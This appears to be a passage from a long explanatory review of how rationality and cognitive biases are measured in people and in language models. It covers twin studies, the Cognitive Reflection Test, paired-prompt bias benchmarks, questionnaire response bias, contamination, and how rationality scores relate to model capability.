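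RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary from a company that sells IQ tests, describes three models that Bates compared. In the first, rationality was separate from intelligence. In the second, the two overlapped, but the reflection test also measured something separate from intelligence. The third model fitted best, and it placed rationality entirely under general intelligence. Bates concluded that irrationality, "far from being what IQ tests miss", is one of the best measures of IQ.

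Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate how much genes contribute to a trait by comparing how alike the two kinds of twins are. They can also compare one twin's intelligence with the other twin's reflection score. If the two match more closely among identical twins, some of the same genes probably affect both. Bates reported that much of the overlap between intelligence and reflection was genetic.

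This genetic overlap is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because traits can share genes without being the same trait. In another twin study, *Heritability of preferred thinking styles and a genetic link to working memory*, shared genes accounted for 60% of the relationship between how much people prefer to think things through and their working memory capacity. It would still be odd to conclude that these are the same trait.

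### How both findings can be right

Bates measured rationality only with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions are mostly arithmetic. Researchers who disagreed about whether this is just a maths test ran a joint study. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,407 people on eight trick questions and eight ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty. The two scores correlated at 0.75, or 0.88 after correction for unreliability, but a statistical model with two abilities fitted the data better than a model with one. Scores on the trick questions were also better at predicting who would avoid tempting wrong answers in questions that needed no maths.

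Bates is right that the reflection test mostly measures ordinary ability, but it also seems to measure a little more, which a smaller study could easily miss. His broader conclusion about irrationality doesn't follow from one short test that has no framing questions and no Linda problem. Burgoyne and colleagues found a much lower correlation when they used tasks like these.

Meyer and colleagues also told people which of their answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score on the trick questions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, and the second scores behaved more like scores on a maths test. This is good evidence that disposition matters, since some people could solve the problems once they knew their first answers were wrong. But people corrected fewer than a quarter of their errors overall, so failing to stop and check can't explain all of them.

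Adding tests together changes the numbers as well. Burgoyne and colleagues note that the full CART had a correlation of 0.695 with a short test of cognitive ability, about twice the top of the range that Stanovich and West gave for single tasks. There is no contradiction here. If each of $k$ tasks has a correlation $r$ with intelligence and a correlation $c$ with each of the other tasks, their total has a correlation of

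$$\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)c}}$$

with intelligence. Twenty tasks with $r = 0.30$ and $c = 0.20$ give 0.61. Intelligence can therefore be a poor guide to whether someone will make one particular error and a fairly good guide to how many errors they will make overall. The CART result does weaken the claim that intelligence tests miss rationality, although they may well miss individual biases.

The most important difference between studies is whether each person sees one version of a question or both. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found across seven studies that cognitive ability was unrelated to many classic biases, including the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect, framing effects and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. In a further experiment, people with higher cognitive ability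 did better on some other problems, such as Wason's cards and arguments whose conclusions are believable but don't follow. In a later article, Stanovich and West specify that cognitive ability is nearly unrelated to several of these biases when each person sees only one version.

In the disease problem, for example, the share of people who choose the certain option is 50 points higher when the question mentions lives saved than when it mentions deaths. Researchers can show each wording to a different group, so that nobody has reason to suspect the wording matters, and check whether this gap is smaller among more intelligent people. When everyone sees both wordings, an intelligent person may notice that saving 200 out of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, and make the two answers match. This design therefore partly measures whether people spot the connection.

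The conjunction fallacy shows the same pattern. Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both statements about Linda, "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", and those who were better at pattern puzzles made fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.39. If separate groups each judge only one of the statements, nobody has a reason to think of the conjunction rule. Intelligence seems to help people much less with noticing that a rule applies than with following it once they have noticed.

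A weak relationship between intelligence and bias could have gone unnoticed in the one-version results, though, so "nearly independent" is a safer conclusion than "independent". No single person has a bias score, so researchers can only compare the size of the bias across groups with different levels of ability, and such comparisons are noisy. Many of the participants were university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, which makes any correlation harder to find.

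### What carries over to language models

Researchers don't have to choose between these designs when they test a language model. They can ask the "lives saved" version in one conversation and the "deaths" version in another. As long as the software carries nothing over, the model has no access to its earlier answer, so researchers can calculate a bias score for each model without hinting that the two questions are related. They can also repeat each question hundreds of times, which reduces the noise that makes human scores so unreliable. Repetition works less well with people, because seeing the Linda problem once slightly changes how they approach it the next time.

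The correlations found in people are a poor guide to results for models. People grow up with similar brains and often similar schooling, which may partly explain why their abilities are correlated. Models have no such shared development. Their benchmark scores also show a general factor, but developers decide what to train, and a new training method could improve mathematics without affecting framing effects, or the reverse. Models from one company may also share much of their training data, so ten of them provide less independent evidence than ten people would.

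Models are also trained on the literature that describes these tests. The bat-and-ball problem may appear many times in a model's training data, usually with the answer and an explanation of why people get it wrong, so a correct reply may show only that the model has learned that problem. Models also learn Bayes' rule and the conjunction rule from this literature. In Stanovich's terms, a leading model has plenty of mindware, so a lack of learned rules is less likely to explain its errors than a person's.

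The distinction between ability and disposition applies better to language models, with one change. A person may give the quick answer to save effort, but there is little reason to think a model finds effort unpleasant. For a model, "disposition" can only mean what it does when nothing in the prompt tells it to check. The second-chance experiment suggests a way to measure this. The difference between a model's first answers and its answers after a warning gives a rough estimate of how many errors came from not checking. The warning should follow correct answers as well as wrong ones, since otherwise it would reveal that the first answer was wrong.

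## How is a reasoning error measured in a language model?

The most direct way to find a reasoning error is to ask a question with one correct answer, such as the medical test or Wason's cards, and check the reply. The share of correct replies is easy to compare between models, but it doesn't explain why a model went wrong. On the medical test, an answer of 90% suggests base-rate neglect, whereas 11% is probably an arithmetic mistake. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which many of the models' wrong answers didn't come from a cognitive bias. Some came from calculation mistakes, and others followed correct reasoning. Measuring base-rate neglect therefore requires counting the tempting answer, such as 90% on the medical test, separately from other wrong answers.

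A model can get some answers right by luck. If it picks at random, it gets a two-option version of the Linda problem right half the time. The four cards in the Wason selection task allow 16 selections, so random picking finds the right one only about 6% of the time. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on the Linda problem but far better than guessing on the selection task.

### Asking the same question in two versions

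Some decisions have no correct answer to check against, such as how much of a marketing budget to spend on social media. For these, researchers can write pairs of questions, like the two versions of the disease problem, and ask the model each one in a separate conversation.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used this design to test 20 models for 30 cognitive biases. They started from a list of 188 biases and chose mostly those that management publications mention most often. For each bias they wrote a neutral template and a manipulated one, both with gaps to fill in. In the neutral template for anchoring, the model plays a manager who chooses what share of a resource to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The manipulated template begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than an arbitrary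 figure, such as 87%.

To fill the gaps, the researchers asked GPT-4o for eight management jobs in each of 25 industries, and for a decision that each manager might face. They reviewed the resulting 200 scenarios by hand. GPT-4o then completed the templates for each scenario. Where both templates had the same gap, the software copied the same words into both, so only the manipulation differed. The benchmark has five variants for each combination of 30 biases and 200 scenarios, which makes 30,000 tests. The researchers checked a random sample of 300 and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

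A paired test needs no answer key, but it measures only consistency, so a model that always picks 50% passes. The test also works only if the added material is irrelevant, but if a boss asks about spending more than 87%, an employee might sensibly take the number as a hint. Because each bias has just one pair of templates, the 1,000 anchoring tests cover many kinds of manager but only one way of introducing an anchor.

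### The size and direction of a bias

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 pairs from this benchmark, put each version to seven models ten times, and calculated a bias score for each pair:

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{treated}} - \text{mean}_{\text{control}}}{n - 1}.$$

Here "treated" refers to the manipulated version and "control" to the neutral one, and $n$ is the number of options on the scale. The factor $k$ is +1 or −1, whichever makes the score positive when a model shifts in the same direction as people do. Suppose a model answers on a 7-point scale, with an average of 3.0 on the neutral version and 4.2 on the manipulated version, and $k = +1$. Then

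$$s = \frac{4.2 - 3.0}{7 - 1} = 0.2,$$

so the manipulation moved the model's answers by a fifth of the length of the scale in the human direction.

Malberg and colleagues had used a different formula. In most of their tests, it divides the difference between two single answers by the larger answer. This gives 0.50 for a move from 1 to 2 and 0.14 for a move from 6 to 7, while Kraishan's formula gives 0.17 for both. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the questions are the same.

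The sign and magnitude of a bias score have to be reported separately because averaging can hide either one. If a model scores +0.4 on one pair and −0.4 on another, its average is zero, the same as for a model that ignored the manipulation both times. Averaging the magnitudes gives 0.4 for the first model and 0 for the second, which much better reflects how easily each is swayed, but it leaves out the direction. On framing, Kraishan's seven models averaged −0.34, so they responded to the wording but moved the opposite way from people. A researcher who checked only for the human bias would have found none and missed this large effect.

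Magnitudes also grow with random variation. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked answers at random. Its average signed score was about zero, as expected, but its average magnitude was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 models. Averaging several answers to each version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If an unbiased model's answers on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, averaging ten answers per version still gives a typical magnitude of about 0.06. Researchers can estimate this baseline by running the neutral version twice and scoring the two runs as a pair.

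A large score, positive or negative, indicates an error only if the two versions are equivalent. Kraishan treats every shift as a response to something irrelevant, but also says that an agent who maximised expected value would produce the reversed pattern on the loss-aversion pairs. If that is right, zero isn't the rational score on those pairs, and the models' large negative scores there may not be errors.

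### Asking the model about itself

Psychologists also study reasoning with questionnaires, in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings". A model can easily fill one in, but it is hard to know what its ratings measure.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used the fact that good questionnaires include statements that point in opposite directions. On a 5-point scale, an anxious person might give 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". Someone with a habit of agreeing gives 4 to both. If $F$ is the average rating on statements of the first kind and $R$ the average on their opposites, then

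$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{response bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3.$$

The anxious person has a trait score of 4 and a response bias of 0, while the habitual agreer has an average trait score of 3 and a response bias of 1.

The researchers compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-statement personality questionnaire. Response bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the differences between people, but 81 to 90% of the differences between models. Five of the models gave the same number to every statement. The bias was weaker in the most capable models, though still stronger than in the average person. Any model that tends to agree would therefore get a high rationality score on a questionnaire in which most statements praise careful thinking.

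Self-ratings also predict behaviour poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) rewrote questionnaire statements as 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice, and compared 25 models' advice with their self-ratings. Models often agreed that one should think before acting, but then recommended the impulsive option.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the questionnaires were part of the problem, since broad personality traits hardly predict specific behaviour in people either. They asked 11 models about the exact behaviour being tested, for example how carefully they intended to play a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 over three tasks, about as high as in people. In separate conversations, it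 fell sharply for most models, although some correlation remained for honesty and implicit bias. In a single conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and act on them, so the questionnaire may be causing the behaviour it seems to predict. People rarely give a model a questionnaire before asking it for advice, so the results from separate conversations matter more.

### The "Rationality Check!" benchmark

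Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark that combines all these methods and adds games. It divides rationality into six domains, and they used it to test 20 models, mostly from 2022 to 2024.

| Domain | What the model does | What raises its score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Questionnaires on self-reflection, emotions and enjoyment of hard thinking | High self-ratings |
| Cognitive science | Trick questions, logic, Wason's cards, questionnaires on thinking style | Correct answers and high self-ratings |
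| Decision-making | A questionnaire on decision styles, Linda and base-rate questions | A "rational" style and few biases |
| Economics | Confidence ratings, gambles, questions about risk | Little overconfidence, caution and few biases |
| Game theory | Auctions, prisoner's dilemmas and other games against copies of itself | Moves close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone |
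| Collective rationality | Cooperation and coordination games, answering questions as a group | High payoffs and accurate group answers |

The prompts tell the model to act like a survey participant or a human player, so it is unclear whether a self-rating describes the model or the person it was told to imitate.

The benchmark's results give little reason to trust the self-ratings. On a questionnaire about preferring rational thought, scaled from 0 to 1, Qwen-32b rated itself 1.00, but it scored 0.33 on the abstract version of Wason's card task, or one question out of three. Of the six models compared, the two that scored 0.33 on the cards had an average self-rating of 0.93, while the four with perfect scores averaged 0.81. Six models and three questions are too few to establish that self-ratings are misleading in general, but these results don't show that self-ratings measure reasoning.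 Yet the overall score for cognitive science is a plain average of 17 results, at least four of which come from questionnaires, so a high self-rating raises a model's overall score as much as an equally high score on the cards.

Some of the scoring rules also conflict. One task offers a 50% chance of winning $80 and a 50% chance of losing $50, which is worth $15 on average. Turning it down counts as loss aversion and lowers the score. But on a questionnaire in the same domain, a lower willingness to take risks counts as more rational. A model with a consistent attitude to risk will therefore tend to score well on one and poorly on the other.

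The benchmark's opposite rules for the prisoner's dilemma can both be right, depending on how likely the game is to continue. Two players who cooperate get 40 points each, and two who betray each other, or defect, get 25 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player gets 12, so defecting pays more in a single round. For the open-ended game, suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that each player will defect for good once betrayed. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting when

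$$\frac{40}{1-\delta} \ge 50 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.4.

Averaging the two results is harder to justify. A model that always defects does well on the single round and badly on the open-ended game, and a model that always cooperates does the reverse. Their averages may be similar, though neither has adapted to the game. Reporting how much a model's choices change between the two games would be more informative. The ten-round version is the hardest case. In standard theory, a rational player defects in every round, because cooperating in the last round can't affect later play, which removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. But two copies of a model that always cooperates earn 400 points each instead of 250, and the benchmark gives them a rationality score of zero.

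### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. To check for it, Zhou and colleagues changed the names and numbers in three well-known tests and gave both versions to eight models. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both versions, and most of the other models' scores changed little. But all the scores are multiples of 1/17, so the test apparently had only 17 questions, and one answer changes a score by about 0.06. The changes also left the familiar wording in place, so a model that has memorised how to solve the puzzle about lily pads covering a lake in 48 days can use the same method when the number is 24.

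Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied a form of contamination that is harder to detect, in which the training data contains reworded test problems. They searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, had at least one reworded duplicate. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates they found for a second programming benchmark, and almost none of those for MBPP.

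They then trained models on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by just as much on the unseen half. Even with duplicates as rare as in real training data, about four per 10,000 items, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. These experiments used small models and didn't test for cognitive bias, but the same could easily happen with the bat-and-ball problem. Practice on its many variants might help a model with new trick questions of that type without improving its reasoning elsewhere. A stricter check is to disguise the problem by keeping its structure but removing all the familiar wording.

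### From a reply to a score

Some models tend to choose the option in a certain position or with a certain label, regardless of its content. If the risky choice is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear risk-seeking. This tendency cancels out in a paired test when the options are in the same order in both versions, but it can raise or lower the score in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests.

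Software then has to find the answer in the model's reply. On the scale from 0% to 100%, option 10 stands for 90%, so a reply of "10" could mean either 10% or 90%. Kraishan found that one model gave a quantity instead of an option number in 7.2% of its replies, mostly on anchoring questions, and excluded those replies. Exclusions can also distort a comparison. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested failed to choose any option in a third of the tests, so its surprisingly low measured bias may be misleading.

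Open-ended questions are closer to normal use, and they don't suggest answers to the model. But models often decline to take a side, so Taubenfeld and colleagues had to tell them to commit to one course of action. They then used another model to judge which of two actions each reply recommended. Its judgments matched the researchers' on all 100 replies they checked, so its error rate is unlikely to be above about 3%.

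Model judges are less reliable when they have to give ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own responsiveness with ratings of their actual replies. The self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings from model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. A researcher who relied on the model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

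### Many answers, few questions

A score based on ten right-or-wrong questions can only move in steps of 10 percentage points, a weakness that *CogBias* (2026) acknowledges in one of its own early tests. Repeating the questions doesn't help much, because it doesn't show how the model would answer different questions. Kraishan collected 12,350 replies from only 30 questions, five for each bias.

For this reason, Kraishan treated the five questions as the sample when testing whether a bias was real. The average score for loss aversion was −0.59, and the effect went in the same direction in all seven models. But the size of the effect varied so much between questions that the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03. Counting every reply as independent would have produced a much narrower interval and made the result look more certain than it was.

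### Rationality or just capability?

A benchmark could avoid all these problems and still measure nothing beyond general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) developed a way to check AI safety benchmarks for this, because they worried that companies could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. The same method works for rationality benchmarks.

They applied principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI used, to the scores of several dozen models on 12 capability benchmarks. This gave a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, which they used as each model's capability score. For chat models, it captured 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares only the order of the models, and ranges from 1 for identical rankings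 to −1 for reversed ones.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with capability. A measure of how well models avoid telling users what they want to hear had a correlation of −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation can depend as much on the formula used for scoring as on the subject being tested. One common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20.

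For a rationality benchmark, a high correlation has two possible explanations. The benchmark may be a capability test under another name, or models may really become more rational as they become more capable. One way to tell these apart is to use two different rationality tests, $x$ and $y$, and see whether they are still related among models of equal capability $z$. The partial correlation estimates this:

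$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability. If their correlation with each other is 0.64, it falls to zero after controlling for capability, so capability explains everything they share. If it is 0.8, it falls only to 0.44, so they have something else in common, which could be rationality or just a similar format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a related idea to 56 benchmarks: tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of different abilities.

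Zhou and colleagues found that scores in most of their domains were positively correlated, and that larger models did better. A general ability to be rational could explain both findings, but capability alone could explain them equally well. A low correlation with capability wouldn't show that a test measures rationality either, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

All these correlations need a good number of models. If there is no real relationship, the standard error of a rank correlation is about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$ for $m$ models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports a standard error of 0.27 for its 15 models, which is small enough to tell strong agreement from none but too large to detect a weak relationship. With ten models it is 0.33, so correlations as large as 0.6 can appear by chance.

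The formula also assumes that the models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes when they share a developer or underlying architecture, and that accurate models also share more of their errors. Of the 20 models Zhou and colleagues tested, five came from OpenAI and at least five others were versions of Meta's Llama or built on it. If 20 related models provide only as much information as eight independent ones, the standard error rises from 0.23 to 0.38.

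The choice of models can even reverse a result. *BenchScope* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between MuSR and a benchmark of competition mathematics in a selection of 188 models, but about +0.5 across a wide range of model sizes. Large models generally beat small ones on both benchmarks, so a sample with a wide range of sizes shows a positive correlation even if, among models of similar size, those that do better on one benchmark do worse on the other. Likewise, a study could find that rationality rises with capability across all models but not among the leading ones, which people are most likely to use.

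## Do more capable models make fewer errors on the classic tests?

The earliest results are for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave its largest version, Davinci, twelve short problems from the psychology literature. Davinci got six right. It solved Wason's cards and came close to the correct answer on the taxi problem, but it chose the feminist bank teller and gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. People commonly make all six of the mistakes it made.

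Davinci answered correctly when the four cards appeared in the order A, K, 4, 7, but it picked the A and the K when the order was 4, 7, A, K, so its first answer is poor evidence that it could apply the rule. Binz and Schulz therefore also used more than 13,000 choices between gambles, which the model was less likely to have seen. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance, while Davinci beat chance but did worse than people. Davinci also showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people's choices, including a preference that changed when a question described losses instead of gains.

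### Errors that appeared and then disappeared

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 new questions modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. One replaces the bat and the ball with a potato and a camera. The researchers gave the same questions to 455 people and counted tempting wrong answers separately from other mistakes.

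| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 Davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The weakest models rarely gave the tempting answer because they rarely gave any sensible answer. GPT-1, for example, replied to one question with "a lot". A model has to follow a question fairly well before it can make the tempting mistake, so bias at first rose with capability. Curie gave more correct answers than Davinci-003, but this means little because nearly all of Curie's correct answers came from a type of question that a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number. Bias fell as models improved beyond Davinci-003, so the relationship a study found between bias and capability would depend on which models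 it covered.

Part of the later improvement came from writing out steps, which ChatGPT did in most of its answers. But GPT-4 still got 88% right when the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no reasoning. They also produced a similar improvement in Davinci-003 by showing it solved examples. Its accuracy on questions like the camera one rose from 0 to about 78% after 30 examples. The answer to these questions is always the total minus the price difference, divided by two. A model could learn this formula without getting better at resisting other tempting answers.

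Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, asked seven models from several companies the same twelve questions, ten times each, and judged the reasoning as well as the answer. GPT-4 gave a correct answer with correct reasoning 69.2% of the time, Claude 2 55.0% and GPT-3.5 29.2%. The rate for Meta's Llama 2 was 2.5% for the smallest version and 15.0% for the largest, which refused to answer in 42% of cases. GPT-4 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning another 11.7% of the time, so scoring only its answers would have given it about 81%.

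Most of the wrong answers in this study differed from typical human errors. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 66% of the time, but only a third of those errors matched a known bias. The models also gave different answers when asked the same question again. Davinci-003's errors followed a different pattern, perhaps because the trick questions have one obvious wrong answer, while a longer probability problem can go wrong in many ways. More capable models clearly made fewer errors in both studies, but on harder problems much of the improvement came from avoiding simple confusion.

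### Better beliefs and more human-like choices

The early studies mostly used questions about logic and probability. Bini and colleagues asked ten of these belief questions and six preference questions, and found that answers to the two groups changed in opposite directions as models improved. They tested three models from each of four companies: a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one. Each model answered every question 100 times, and the researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like but irrational, or other.

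| Large recent model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the belief questions, and its choices were also the most human-like. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mostly rational answers to five of the belief questions, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to only two. On the preference questions, Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one.

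Across all four companies, the large recent models gave rational answers to the belief questions 41 percentage points more often than the older models did, but gave rational answers to the preference questions 22 points less often. Compared with the small recent models, they gave rational answers 24 points more often on the belief questions and 32 points less often on the preference questions.

All four large models solved the Linda problem in every run, but only Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both of two gambles that are identical once the initial payment of 1,000 or 2,000 is counted. In all 100 runs, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the certain 500 in the first and gambled to avoid a loss in the second. Both gambles appeared in the same message, which makes it easier for people to notice that they are the same. But the message also included an instruction to treat the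 scenarios as completely separate, and the required format put the choice before the explanation. The models might have done better with more room to compare and calculate. The format can't fully explain the difference, though, because the large models answered most of the belief questions correctly in the same format.

### Forecasts and investments

Bini and colleagues then looked for the same split in two tasks closer to finance. The first used random series in which each value keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the one before it:

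$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The models saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the best forecast after a value of 50 is 10. Someone who believes that $\rho$ is 0.6 will forecast 30, and people tend to make this kind of mistake, expecting recent values to persist more than they do. From a model's forecasts, the researchers could calculate the $\rho$ it seemed to assume.

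The smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overestimated persistence as people do, while the larger ones came close to the true value. But the larger models also overestimated it when they had to forecast five steps ahead. They did the same when the researchers told them what kind of formula generated the series, although a statistician would find that information useful.

In the second task, Bini and colleagues gave each model 1,000 charts of real share prices and asked how much of a fixed sum it would invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. The researchers report that the large models' investments depended more strongly on these returns than the small models' did, and take this as further evidence of human-like preferences, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The small models invested slightly less when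 the eye-catching returns were good. The larger GPT and Gemini models did the same to a lesser degree, so they were closer to ignoring these returns than to following them. Only Claude 3 Opus clearly invested more when the eye-catching returns were good, and only on one of two measures.

### Possible reasons for the split

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback during training may pull a model's choices towards human ones, and that larger models may discover more statistical truths because they have more data and computing power. The first conjecture needs more detail because, according to the paper, all twelve models were trained with human feedback. It could still be right if the newer and larger models received more feedback or were changed more by it.

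Another possible reason is that models memorize what has been written about these tests. Texts about the Linda problem usually give the correct answer, whereas texts about Kahneman and Tversky's gambles usually report what most people chose. A model that memorized more of its training text could therefore become more accurate on the Linda problem and more human-like on the gambles, even if its reasoning hadn't changed. This wouldn't explain the forecasting results, because the researchers generated those series themselves.

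### Telling a model to be rational

If the models could choose rationally but didn't by default, a reminder should help. Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 points on the belief questions, although the second increase could easily be due to chance. Asking the models to answer as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational choices by 3.9 points.

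On three questions about gambles, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor sentence, and found no improvement over the sentence alone. They also tried a summary of the biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found, with a warning to avoid them. This lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded the models. The summary may also have prompted the biased choices by describing them in detail.

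These results give little support to the idea that the models had a hidden ability to choose rationally. They don't rule it out either, because the standard answer format put the choice first, and any calculation written afterward couldn't have affected it.

### Larger models on other tests

Zhou and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between a model's size and its overall rationality score. On their 17 questions about base rates, conjunctions and cognitive reflection, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got two right, and GPT-4o got fifteen. But a version of Qwen2.5 from a year after Llama 2, also with 7 billion parameters, got twelve. Better training therefore accounts for much of the apparent effect of size.

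GPT-4o still failed two of the three abstract versions of Wason's card task, though it solved all three versions that used everyday rules, such as a minimum drinking age. Most models, including GPT-4, scored lower than people in the benchmark's strategic games, where cooperation often counts as irrational.

On the paired management decisions that Malberg and colleagues wrote, the 20 models had average bias magnitudes between 0.32 and 0.41, with no clear relation to size or to how highly users rated the models. GPT-4o scored 0.37 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.35. The versions of Llama with 405 billion and 3 billion parameters both scored 0.37. These results are only weak evidence that choices don't become more rational as models improve, because differences in random variation could hide a fall in bias.

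The largest comparison, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models for eight biases. The researchers wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists and filled them in with different details. The share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share fell from 57% at 0.5 billion parameters to 39% at 7 billion and 31% at 32 billion, then stayed at 31% at 72 billion. The researchers conclude that size helps much less beyond about 32 billion parameters.

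They also report that size can reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure matches the percentage-point gap between o4-mini and the smallest Qwen2.5. The two models had different developers and training, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

The average also hides large differences between biases. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5, answers that judged a risk by how easily an example comes to mind fell from 36% to 2%. Answers that relied on a stereotype rose slightly, from 57% to 60%. But the scoring of the stereotype questions is doubtful. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are in a room, one in overalls and the other in a shirt and dress trousers, and picking the second as the therapist counts as a bias. Suppose that half of electricians and one in twenty therapists wear overalls, and that everyone else wears a shirt. The odds that the person in the shirt is the therapist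 are then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.5} = 19,$$

or 19 to 1. A model that reasons well about clothing as evidence would be marked as biased here, so the lack of progress may be the fault of the questions.

Knipper and colleagues' results on gambles were the opposite of Bini and colleagues'. The share of biased answers fell from 62% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 35% in one with 70 billion. But one of their examples offers a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average, and counts choosing the 100 as biased, although disliking risk isn't an error. A model that calculates the average and picks the larger number will do well on such questions, and more capable models are better at calculating. The two identical gambles in Bini and colleagues' test are a stricter measure of rational choice because they test consistency.

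### Why the split matters, and how firm it is

If beliefs and choices really move in opposite directions, no single score can show how rationality changes with capability. Given the changes that Bini and colleagues found between the older and the large recent models, the expected change on a test in which a share $w$ of the questions concern beliefs is, in percentage points,

$$41w - 22(1 - w),$$

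which is zero when $w$ is about 0.35. A test made up of 60% belief questions would show models becoming more rational by about 16 points, and one with 20% would show them becoming less rational by about 9. Both would be describing the same models.

The claim that rationality rises with capability holds up well for beliefs about standard problems, where Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to every question. For choices, the data suggest the opposite, and a model that did very well on the belief questions could still choose differently depending on whether a question mentioned gains or losses.

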